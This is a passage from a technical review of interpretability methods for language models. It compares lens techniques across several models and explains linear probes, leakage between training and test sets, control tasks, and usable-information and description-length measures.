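To answer "the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun", a model has to work out *Mars*, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known single-token intermediate like *Mars*. They applied the three lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at one chosen position per prompt and checked whether the intermediate was among the top *k* tokens at any layer. Each lens's score combines the results for many values of *k*, and a lens that always ranked the intermediate first would score 1.

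The table describes the six types. Most of the examples come from *R-lens*, a follow-up from August 2026 that used similar prompts, and the arithmetic example comes from Nanda.

| Prompt type | Example | Intermediate | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | Colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | *Mars* | Modest |
| Association | A woman can't shop for groceries without strangers pointing phones at her | *fame* | Modest |
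| Multilingual | The opposite of *grande*, asked in Spanish | *small* | Substantial |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) × 2 | *seven* | Substantial |
| Poetry | First line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | *dog*, a rhyme for the next line | Substantial |
| Typo | "our favorite resturant" | *restaurant* | Substantial |

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets and the tuned lens scored lowest, recovering almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the chosen position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that mainly predicts the next token was unlikely to show the intermediate.

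Readings of single prompts show how the lenses fail. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, from 0 for the first to 100 for the last. On the planet question, the J-lens showed *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The logit lens also showed *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as *vah* and *valea*. The tuned lens showed *red* from layer 38 onwards. *Mars* appeared in its lists at some layers, but it ranked below words that suited the final answer.

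The lenses differed most on inputs other than ordinary prose. When the input was the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein or a face drawn in keyboard characters, the J-lens showed a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens showed mostly noise. The tuned lens showed the next letter of the sequence for the protein and blank space for the face.

The tests measure what the J-lens was designed to find, so it is unsurprising that it outperformed the tuned lens. The comparison with the logit lens is more informative, because neither lens is trained to predict the output. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same content, but somewhat less reliably, particularly in earlier layers. They also found that changing activations along J-lens directions affected the model's answers more than changing them along the other lenses' directions.

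### Agreement with the output and with each other

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how closely each lens matched Sonnet 4.5's actual next-token distribution, and the ranking was the reverse of the one for finding intermediates. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, and the J-lens had the highest KL divergence through most of the network. The team considers the J-lens's poor match a strength, because a lens that shows the final answer early hides the steps that lead to it. At the very least, the reversal suggests that next-token accuracy is a poor measure of whether a lens can find an intermediate.

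In roughly the first third of the network, no two lenses agreed on their top tokens, and none gave meaningful readings. Yet the lens vectors of the logit lens and the tuned lens pointed in nearly the same directions there, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Their readings differed because of the tuned lens's bias term, which a comparison of lens vectors leaves out. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readings fell almost to zero.

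The learned matrix A_ℓ therefore had almost no effect in these layers, and the tuned lens's early advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_ℓ. Because b_ℓ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the particular prompt. It can still make predictions more accurate on average, for instance by raising the scores of common words, so an accurate early prediction from the tuned lens is weak evidence about what the activation contains.

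The J-lens adds the most in the early middle of the network, from about layer 38 to layer 58, where it began to recover intermediates that the logit lens mostly missed. Over these layers, the cosine similarity between the two lenses' vectors rose from near 0 to around 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely matched. Their readings converged between layers 62 and 92, while the tuned lens kept showing the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three lenses gave the model's next-token prediction.

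### Tests on Qwen, GPT-2 and DeepSeek

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts, left out the first four tokens of each because their activations were unusually large, and wrote new test sets for the six prompt types.

The multilingual and typo results replicated. Nanda counts the association result as a success despite its poor scores, because the test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked far higher than unrelated ones. That judgement is plausible but rests on reading individual examples. The multihop result was ambiguous. Swapping one intermediate for another changed the model's answer, but swapping the answers' own lens vectors always worked better. The vectors for *France* and *Paris* may be related, in which case changing *France*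 would affect *Paris* without any intermediate step. The poetry and arithmetic replications failed, which Nanda says may be due to experimental error or a weaker model.

The review concludes that the core claims replicated, which suggests more than two clear successes out of six. Nanda also bases that conclusion on other experiments, including one that found a weak positive effect when the team swapped the concepts the model was asked to report. The replication supports the claim that the J-lens finds intermediates in a second model family, but it doesn't establish how large the lens's advantage is or that it extends to all six kinds of prompt.

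An independent experimenter compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, using 60 prompts. The test measured how highly each lens, at each layer, ranked the token that the model itself put first. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43 throughout. With J set to the identity matrix, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should.

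This metric favors lenses that predict the next token well, and the J-lens also came last at next-token prediction in Anthropic's own comparison. The GPT-2 test didn't measure unspoken intermediates, so the J-lens's poor result doesn't contradict the claim about them.

A second measurement, which is harder to dismiss, compared the lenses on tokens one to five places further on, where the J-lens's average over later positions ought to help. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse by 8 to 9 natural-log units at every distance, giving those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 units at one place ahead to about 7 at three to five places ahead. Upcoming words in ordinary text are still not the same as unspoken intermediates, and many of them are commas and other common tokens that a lens can score well on without using information from the activation.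 But a gap this large suggests that the J-lens's fitted matrix was poor, at least for these models.

The fitting procedure may partly explain the J-lens's poor results. The first version used only 30 text sequences, though raising this to 150 changed little. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900, and leaving out 32 improved it to about 400. Evidently, unusually large activations near the start of a text can distort the average used to fit the lens. Even with these changes, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less to correct. An improvement over the logit lens in a small model therefore can't be assumed without testing the J-lens on that model.

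Brauer, Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) did look for intermediate results in their comparison on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters. They asked the model for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. The prompt placed ten dots between the question and the answer, and the model had to reply without writing out any steps. They then looked for the two atomic numbers and their sum in the activations.

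On the 244 examples that the model got right, the two lenses did almost equally well. At its best layer and position, the logit lens ranked the first atomic number above all other whole numbers in 78.7% of examples, and the J-lens did so in 77.5%. The figures for the logit lens and the J-lens were 57.8% and 59.8%, respectively, for the second atomic number, and 88.5% and 88.1% for the sum. For each of the three numbers, both lenses peaked at the same layer and position.

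This is good evidence that the logit lens missed little on this task. We can conclude less about the J-lens in general, because the peaks fell at layers 50, 51 and 59 of a 61-layer model, and the two lenses had also converged in the late layers of Sonnet 4.5. Brauer and colleagues fitted their J-lens to the last layer, which Gurnee and colleagues avoided. On DeepSeek V3, this raised the scores of all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network. It didn't inflate the results, because numbers were ranked only against each other. The check is not fully independent of Anthropic, where Marks works.

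*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a small advantage for the J-lens over the logit lens in Minerva-7B. It counted the prompts on which the correct answer ranked in a lens's top ten although the model did not give it. In the middle layers, there were 25 such prompts with the J-lens and 21 with the logit lens. On the four that the logit lens missed, the correct token ranked 8th or 9th in the J-lens and between 17th and 21st in the logit lens, so a slightly looser threshold would have removed most or all of the difference.

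The J-lens's advantage across these models ranges from substantial on some Sonnet 4.5 prompts to none on DeepSeek V3's sums. Once J_ℓ is computed, running both lenses takes only one extra matrix multiplication per reading, and a concept that appears in both is less likely to be an artefact of either.

### Early layers and single tokens

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readings are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. The large gap that Yan and colleagues measured in early layers suggests that the lens misses concepts that are there.

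*R-lens* provides more direct evidence. It changes only the backward pass that computes the derivatives. For example, it treats the number by which normalization divides an activation as a constant, so that errors build up less over many layers. In most of the models tested, though not in the smallest ones, the R-lens surfaced intermediates in the first half of the layers more often than the J-lens did. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, *Japan* appeared at *sushi* in layer 2 with the R-lens and in layer 14 with the J-lens.

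At least some of the early noise therefore comes from the J-lens itself. But a reading at layer 2 may reflect only a general association between *sushi* and *Japan*, so it doesn't show that the model has begun to answer the question.

Like the logit lens, these corrected versions can show only single tokens, so the J-lens can show only *phot* for *photosynthesis*. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a "template lens", which builds vectors for whole words from example passages and recovers the full word.

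A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are connected. If a reading contains *spider*, *legs* and *eight*, the model has probably worked out how many legs a spider has, but we have to infer this from the words.

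## Linear probes

A lens can only rank vocabulary tokens, so it cannot output a latitude or the distance between two words in a parse tree. Researchers can train a linear probe to predict any property for which they have labelled examples. The probe is a linear classifier if the property is a category and a linear regression if it is a quantity. Training the probe does not change the language model.

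### Procedure

1. Choose a property, such as whether the answer to a question is correct.
2. Collect examples and label each one.
3. Run the model on every example and record the activation at one layer and one token position, often the last token.
4. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping related examples in the same set.
5. Fit the probe on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings such as the layer.
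6. Measure how well the probe predicts the labels in the test set.

*LUMOS* (2026) follows this recipe to test whether activations distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Each question appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. If possible, the incorrect answer is a mistake the model generated. The activation comes from the last token of the answer. Each layer gets its own probe, and the best layer is the one whose probe has the highest AUROC on the validation data. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

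Small mistakes in the third step can change the result. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe on Mistral-7B scored at chance (0.534) when the code inserted the beginning-of-text marker twice. Removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer.

### Keeping related examples together

Examples often come in families, such as several questions about one person or two versions of one prompt. If a family is split between the training and test sets, the probe can learn to recognize the family instead of the property.

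*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect with questions about scientists, using probes that predict whether a model's answer is right. A nonlinear probe on a Llama model had an AUROC of 0.765 when all the questions about a person were in the same set, and 0.904 when questions were split at random. The gap was similar for Mistral (0.681 and 0.867) and Qwen (0.713 and 0.863). A second detection method gained less than 0.03 from the random split, so leaks raise some methods' scores much more than others'.

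Leakage between the training and test sets can also lower a probe's accuracy. The examples in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* come in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. Under a random split, the probe gave many test examples the label of their near-copy in the training set, and its accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 56%. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that leakage inflated the accuracy of an earlier version of its probe to 84.5%, because the test set contained exact mirror images of training examples. To prevent this, the paper counts the families of examples that appear on both sides of the split and requires the count to be zero.

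Some datasets don't have this problem. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors in written reasoning on five models, and the AUROCs from grouped and ungrouped splits agreed to within 0.003. A researcher has to run the grouped split to find out whether this is true of a given dataset.

Even a perfect split doesn't help if the two classes differ in some irrelevant way throughout the data. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a caption classifier's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.730 once both classes had the same formatting.

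### Three ways to fit a direction

Logistic regression is the usual probe for a yes-or-no property. It learns a vector *w* and a number *b*, and gives an activation *h* the probability

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *b* sets the threshold. With labels *y* of 1 for yes and 0 for no, training minimizes

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the cross-entropy over the *N* training examples. The second part penalizes long vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For more than two classes, the probe learns one vector per class and applies softmax to the scores.

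The penalty matters because an activation contains thousands of numbers and a researcher may have only a few hundred examples. Some direction will then often separate the training classes perfectly. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR* that making *w* longer in that direction then always lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty there is no best finite *w*. They choose λ on validation data and rescale each number in the activations using statistics from the training set alone.

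Ridge regression is the usual choice for quantities, such as a year or a latitude. It minimizes the squared error plus the same kind of penalty:

Σ (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show what this penalty does by rotating the activations so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated. The weight on each coordinate is then its covariance with the label, divided by its variance plus λ/n, where *n* is the number of examples. Suppose one coordinate has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the label, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The second covariance could easily be sampling noise in a set of 100 examples. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the almost constant coordinate dominates the probe's direction. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights are 0.24 and 0.01.

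The same thing happens in a real model. Emneby and colleagues predicted people's birth years from activations of Llama-2-7B, after scaling the years to a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the mean squared error was 0.05 on the training examples but 0.38 on held-out ones. With a strong penalty, the errors were 0.27 and 0.28, respectively.

The third method, the difference of class means, needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other. Of all directions of the same length, this difference has the greatest covariance with the label, and a ridge probe approaches the same direction as its penalty grows. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places the boundary between the classes halfway between the two averages along this direction.

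Logistic regression and the difference of means can give quite different directions. Suppose the first number of an activation is *s* + *n* and the second is *n*, where *s* is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and *n* is unrelated noise. The class means differ only in the first number, so the difference of means uses only that number and makes mistakes when the noise is large. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which leaves *s*. It classifies better, but it puts as much weight on the second number as on the first, even though the second number is only noise, so a large weight in a probe doesn't show that the model stores the property there.

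### Alain and Bengio's probes

The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the same categories as the network itself, without letting the probe influence the network. One of their networks was ResNet-50, which has residual connections like a transformer's and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The probes' error on validation images fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block, 77% about halfway through and 31% after the last block.

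Probe accuracy improves steadily from layer to layer, even though a layer can't add information about the image. Alain and Bengio explain that the layers make the information easier to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but people can recognize the lion only in the photograph. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the categories linearly separable, so the improvement across the earlier layers is a by-product, which surprised them.

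Part of the improvement may come from later probes receiving more numbers. Each channel of a layer was reduced to a single number to keep the probes small, so the probe at the input received 3 numbers and the one after the last block received 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the extra numbers can't explain all of the improvement.

In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained. Layers with random weights can make categories easier to separate, so a good probe score doesn't show that the model learned to represent the property. In language models, probe accuracy often peaks in the middle layers, as Lee and colleagues report for several properties.

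Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network they built with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first half, which the network's overall error would not have revealed.

### From syntax to geography

Alain and Bengio pointed out that a probe can predict labels other than the ones the network was trained on. Research on language models depends on this, because linguists and other researchers want to know about properties that the model never receives as labels.

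Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for grammatical structure. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The cats that chased the dog slept", *cats* and *slept* are one link apart, because *cats* is the subject. *Dog* and *slept* are neighbours in the sentence but three links apart. Hewitt and Manning trained a matrix *B* so that for any two words with activations hᵢ and hⱼ,

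‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between the words

This worked for BERT and for ELMo, another early language model, but not for simpler baselines. The result suggested that these models represent the words of a sentence in a way that reflects its grammar, although neither was trained on parse trees. Some doubt remains about what the probe detects. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on simpler cues that correlate with it.

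In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2 models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted ridge regressions to predict coordinates and dates from these activations. Their probes reached an R² of about 0.9 for the coordinates of places worldwide and about 0.8 for the death years of historical figures. They took this as evidence that the models learn coherent representations of the real world and not just a large collection of superficial statistics.

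Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this conclusion by giving the same kind of probe much simpler inputs. He used 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures from the original study and kept its split into training and test sets. One set of inputs came from GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. A name's vector was the average of its words' vectors. Another set came from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, so two towns with the same name have different vectors. The table shows results for the 5,984 places and 4,707 figures in the test set that have an article vector.

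| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

Fixed vectors reproduce much of the original result, so a high R² alone doesn't show that a model has built a map or a timeline. The comparison favors the article vectors, because they are already matched to the right place or person, whereas the language model has to work out which one each name refers to. Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same R² for places, but Pythia's typical error is half as large, so some of its errors must be very large.

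Most of the accuracy comes from placing items in the right country or century. Guessing the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the Llama probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with true latitude and 0.24 with true longitude. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that identified the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The first probe had evidently fitted the large differences between countries and missed finer information in the activations, which partly explains its low correlations.

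Barenholtz also left out one continent at a time when training the probes. On the missing continent, every probe did worse than guessing that continent's average position. A probe that had found directions for latitude and longitude that worked everywhere should have done better. Llama-2 may still have such directions, because the probes may have relied on cues about particular countries instead.

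### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), for example, uses one with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Nonlinear probes can find everything that linear probes can and more, which is an argument both for and against using them.

Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular, and the second number does the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree when the two numbers are equal. No straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a linear probe for agreement gets at most three of the four cases right. A nonlinear probe can get all four right by comparing the two numbers itself, even if the model never compares them. If a linear probe succeeds on a later layer, the model has probably already compared the two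 numbers by that layer.

One argument for nonlinear probes is that the models themselves are nonlinear. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that only the final layer has to make information linearly separable, so earlier layers may well store it in other forms. Belinkov also reports the argument that anyone measuring how much information an activation contains should use the most powerful probe available, because a weaker one will underestimate the amount.

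Davies and Khakzar also give the extreme example of systems that caption images by passing the output of a fixed image encoder to a language model. The language model could count as a very powerful probe of the encoder, but few people would conclude from a fluent caption that the encoder itself can produce fluent text.

The choice between linear and nonlinear probes often makes little difference to the conclusions. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate on both models, but with either kind of probe, the same model scored higher and its accuracy rose until layer 20 and then fell. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the two kinds by selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy it can reach on randomly assigned labels. Linear probes usually did at least as well as nonlinear ones for English word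 forms, but nonlinear probes did better in Turkish for several families of models.

A linear probe is therefore a better starting point than a nonlinear one. It is also easier to fit, since its training loss has no misleading local minima, and it gives researchers a direction to use in later experiments. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is recoverable, but Barez and colleagues advise extra checks before claiming that the model represents the property.

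Changing the label is sometimes enough to make a linear probe work. In models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, a linear probe that predicts a number from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday will predict poorly, because those two days are adjacent on the circle but have the labels furthest apart. Two linear probes that predict the sine and cosine of each day's angle can succeed. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, developed a probe that learns suitable transformations of the label from data, and applied it to the release dates of 29,503 songs, books and films.

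### Properties without a token

Researchers can use a probe to look for a concept that has no entry in the model's vocabulary, as long as they have labeled examples. For instance, they can train a probe for "black hole", which the logit lens can't show, on sentences that do and do not involve black holes. They can also look for properties that people wouldn't normally express in a word, such as a distance in a parse tree or whether the model is being deceptive.

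The first drawback of linear probes is that training them requires labeled data. Hewitt and Manning needed sentences with parse trees, and a probe for deception needs examples in which someone knows that the model is deceiving. Labels may be expensive or wrong, and for some properties people disagree about what the labels should be.

The second drawback is that the researcher has to choose in advance what to look for. A latitude probe outputs a latitude for any activation, even one from a sentence that has nothing to do with location, and its output doesn't indicate that the activation is mainly about something else. The logit lens, by contrast, can show a word that nobody thought to look for.

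The third drawback is that the direction depends on the training examples. If all the incorrect answers in a dataset are absurd, a probe for correctness may learn to detect absurdity. One precaution is to use the model's own mistakes, as *LUMOS* does where it can. Another is to test the probe on a kind of example that was absent from its training data. "The Knowing-Saying Gap" trained probes on four types of reasoning error and tested them on a fifth. The probes still detected the errors, so they had learned something more general than the marks of each type. The geography probes failed the equivalent test when Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data.

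## What a probe's accuracy does and does not measure

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a probe succeeds. If a linear probe labels words by part of speech with 97% accuracy, the activations may represent part of speech in a form that a linear classifier can read. But the probe may instead have learned the task itself, for instance by memorizing which tag goes with which word. It may also rely on something that merely correlates with the label in this dataset, such as the format of the text.

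### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Its control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. For example, *dog* might always be tagged as a verb and *quickly* as a plural noun. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

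The table shows their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo, with about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. It scored almost as well on random tags as on real ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on real tags and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorized a great deal, since it got 71% of the random tags right.

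Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so identifying the word gives a probe a good clue to its tag.

The method assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by training probes for random tags on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The linear probe scored 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the copy. A nonlinear probe scored 69.6% and 45.7%. If the probe alone memorized the labels, its score should not depend on the model. Presumably training GPT-2 makes words easier to tell apart in its activations,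 which helps with any task that depends on recognizing them. Low selectivity can therefore result from activations that identify words well rather than from a probe that is too powerful.

The objection weakens the case for using selectivity to rank layers or models, but a low score on the control task still shows that this probe could not have memorized much from these activations.

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard check in their November 2026 review, but researchers now often design the random labels to rule out a particular shortcut.

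Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't, and used a linear probe to predict this label from the activation. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a token's position in the reasoning.

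They used two controls for this shortcut:

- The *origin control* gives every activation at the same position one random label. A probe can predict it only by working out the position.
- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. Each position keeps its success rate, which is all that a probe can learn.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. Position therefore explains little of the probes' success.

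However, if most activations from some questions recover the answer, a probe could beat both controls just by recognizing those easier questions. Shuffling labels across questions removes the difference between easy and hard questions from the control data but not from the real data. The probe might still be unable to tell a useful activation from a useless one in the same chain of reasoning. Computing the AUROC separately for each question would test this.

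### The data processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between finding a property and learning the task. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the activation:

I(label; activation) = H(label) − H(label | activation)

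Here H is entropy, and the vertical bar means "given". The data processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with anything else. A model computes its activations from the text, so

I(label; activation) ≤ I(label; text)

If no two sentences produce the same activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, one could in principle recover a sentence from its activations. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

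A probe can only extract information that the activation already contains, and some probes extract more of it than others. A probe's cross-entropy is never below the true H(label | activation), so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalize memorization, since it is part of knowing a language. But their argument also undermines probing, because if an activation always contains as much information about the label as the text does, even a perfect probe measures only a property of the language.

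"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) proposed measuring how much more information an activation gives about a linguistic property than a simpler input does. It compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and to 0.23 bits given BERT's activation. In six languages, BERT did no better than fastText. In Basque, for example, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.29 bits with fastText.

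BERT's activation identifies the word, so it contains all the information in a fixed vector for that word. The probe still did worse on BERT in Basque because it failed to extract all of that information with a limited training set. Mutual information does not measure how hard information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves concluded that researchers should define *ease of extraction*.

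### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. Their motivating example is an intercepted message in code. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They therefore measure information relative to a family of predictors V, such as all linear probes:

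I_V(activation → label) = H_V(label) − H_V(label | activation)

H_V(label | activation) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family V can achieve when given the activation. H_V(label) is the same quantity for predictors without the activation as input. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(label) − H_V(label | activation) is ordinary mutual information. A model's output layer can also serve as the family of predictors.

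Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so computation can create it. In the earlier example of subject–verb agreement, the activation marks only whether each of the two words is singular or plural. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe by cross-entropy gives every case a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information about agreement is zero. If a later layer compares the two words and writes the result into the residual stream, the linearly usable information rises to one bit. The layer has not added any mutual information about agreement, but it has made a comparison that a linear probe could not make.

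*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Giving every possible sentence its own number would preserve all the mutual information in BERT's activations, but nobody would call the numbers an equally good representation. The paper concludes that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information.

To estimate usable information, a researcher subtracts the probe's loss on held-out examples from the entropy of the labels. A balanced yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit, so if a linear probe has a held-out loss of 0.3 bits, the estimate is 0.7 bits. Most software reports the loss in natural-log units, where 0.3 bits is 0.21. If nine labels in ten were "no", the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, and the same loss would give an estimate of 0.17 bits.

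The estimate tends to be too low, because the trained probe is rarely the best in its family, and the error can be large. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, a probe for the letter of a multiple-choice answer was right 66% of the time, against 25% by chance. Yet its loss was 1.307 in natural-log units and the entropy of the labels was 1.267, so the estimate is slightly below zero. A predictor that made the same guesses, but always gave its first choice a probability of 0.66 and split the rest evenly among the other three, would have a loss of about 1.01. The probe's guesses therefore carried information, but its probabilities were badly off. Reporting both accuracy and loss exposes such cases.

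### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a probe's score, which can hide what an activation contributes. Suppose a word's fixed vector is enough to determine the part of speech of unambiguous words, while a later activation represents only how an ambiguous word such as *love* functions in its sentence. A probe on the activation will score worse than a baseline probe on the fixed vector, even though the activation contains information that the fixed vector lacks.

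In conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline concatenated with the activation. The difference between their losses estimates the usable information that the activation adds. For example, if the loss is 0.4 bits with the baseline, 0.5 with the activation and 0.1 with both, subtracting the activation's loss from the baseline's gives −0.1 bits, while conditional probing gives 0.3.

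Conditional probing narrowed the measured gap between ELMo's two layers. Simply subtracting the word-vector baseline gave the first layer 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and the second 0.16, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead halved, so part of it had come from information the word vectors already provided. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades is mainly what the word vector already provides, while the information that depends on context lasts much longer.

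### Description length

Usable information depends on how well the best probe in a family can do, not on how many examples it takes to find that probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that depends on both. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

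In the *online code*, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. With 45 possible tags, this takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, per label. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, and a label with predicted probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the labels have been sent. If a probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early blocks take many bits and the total code is long.

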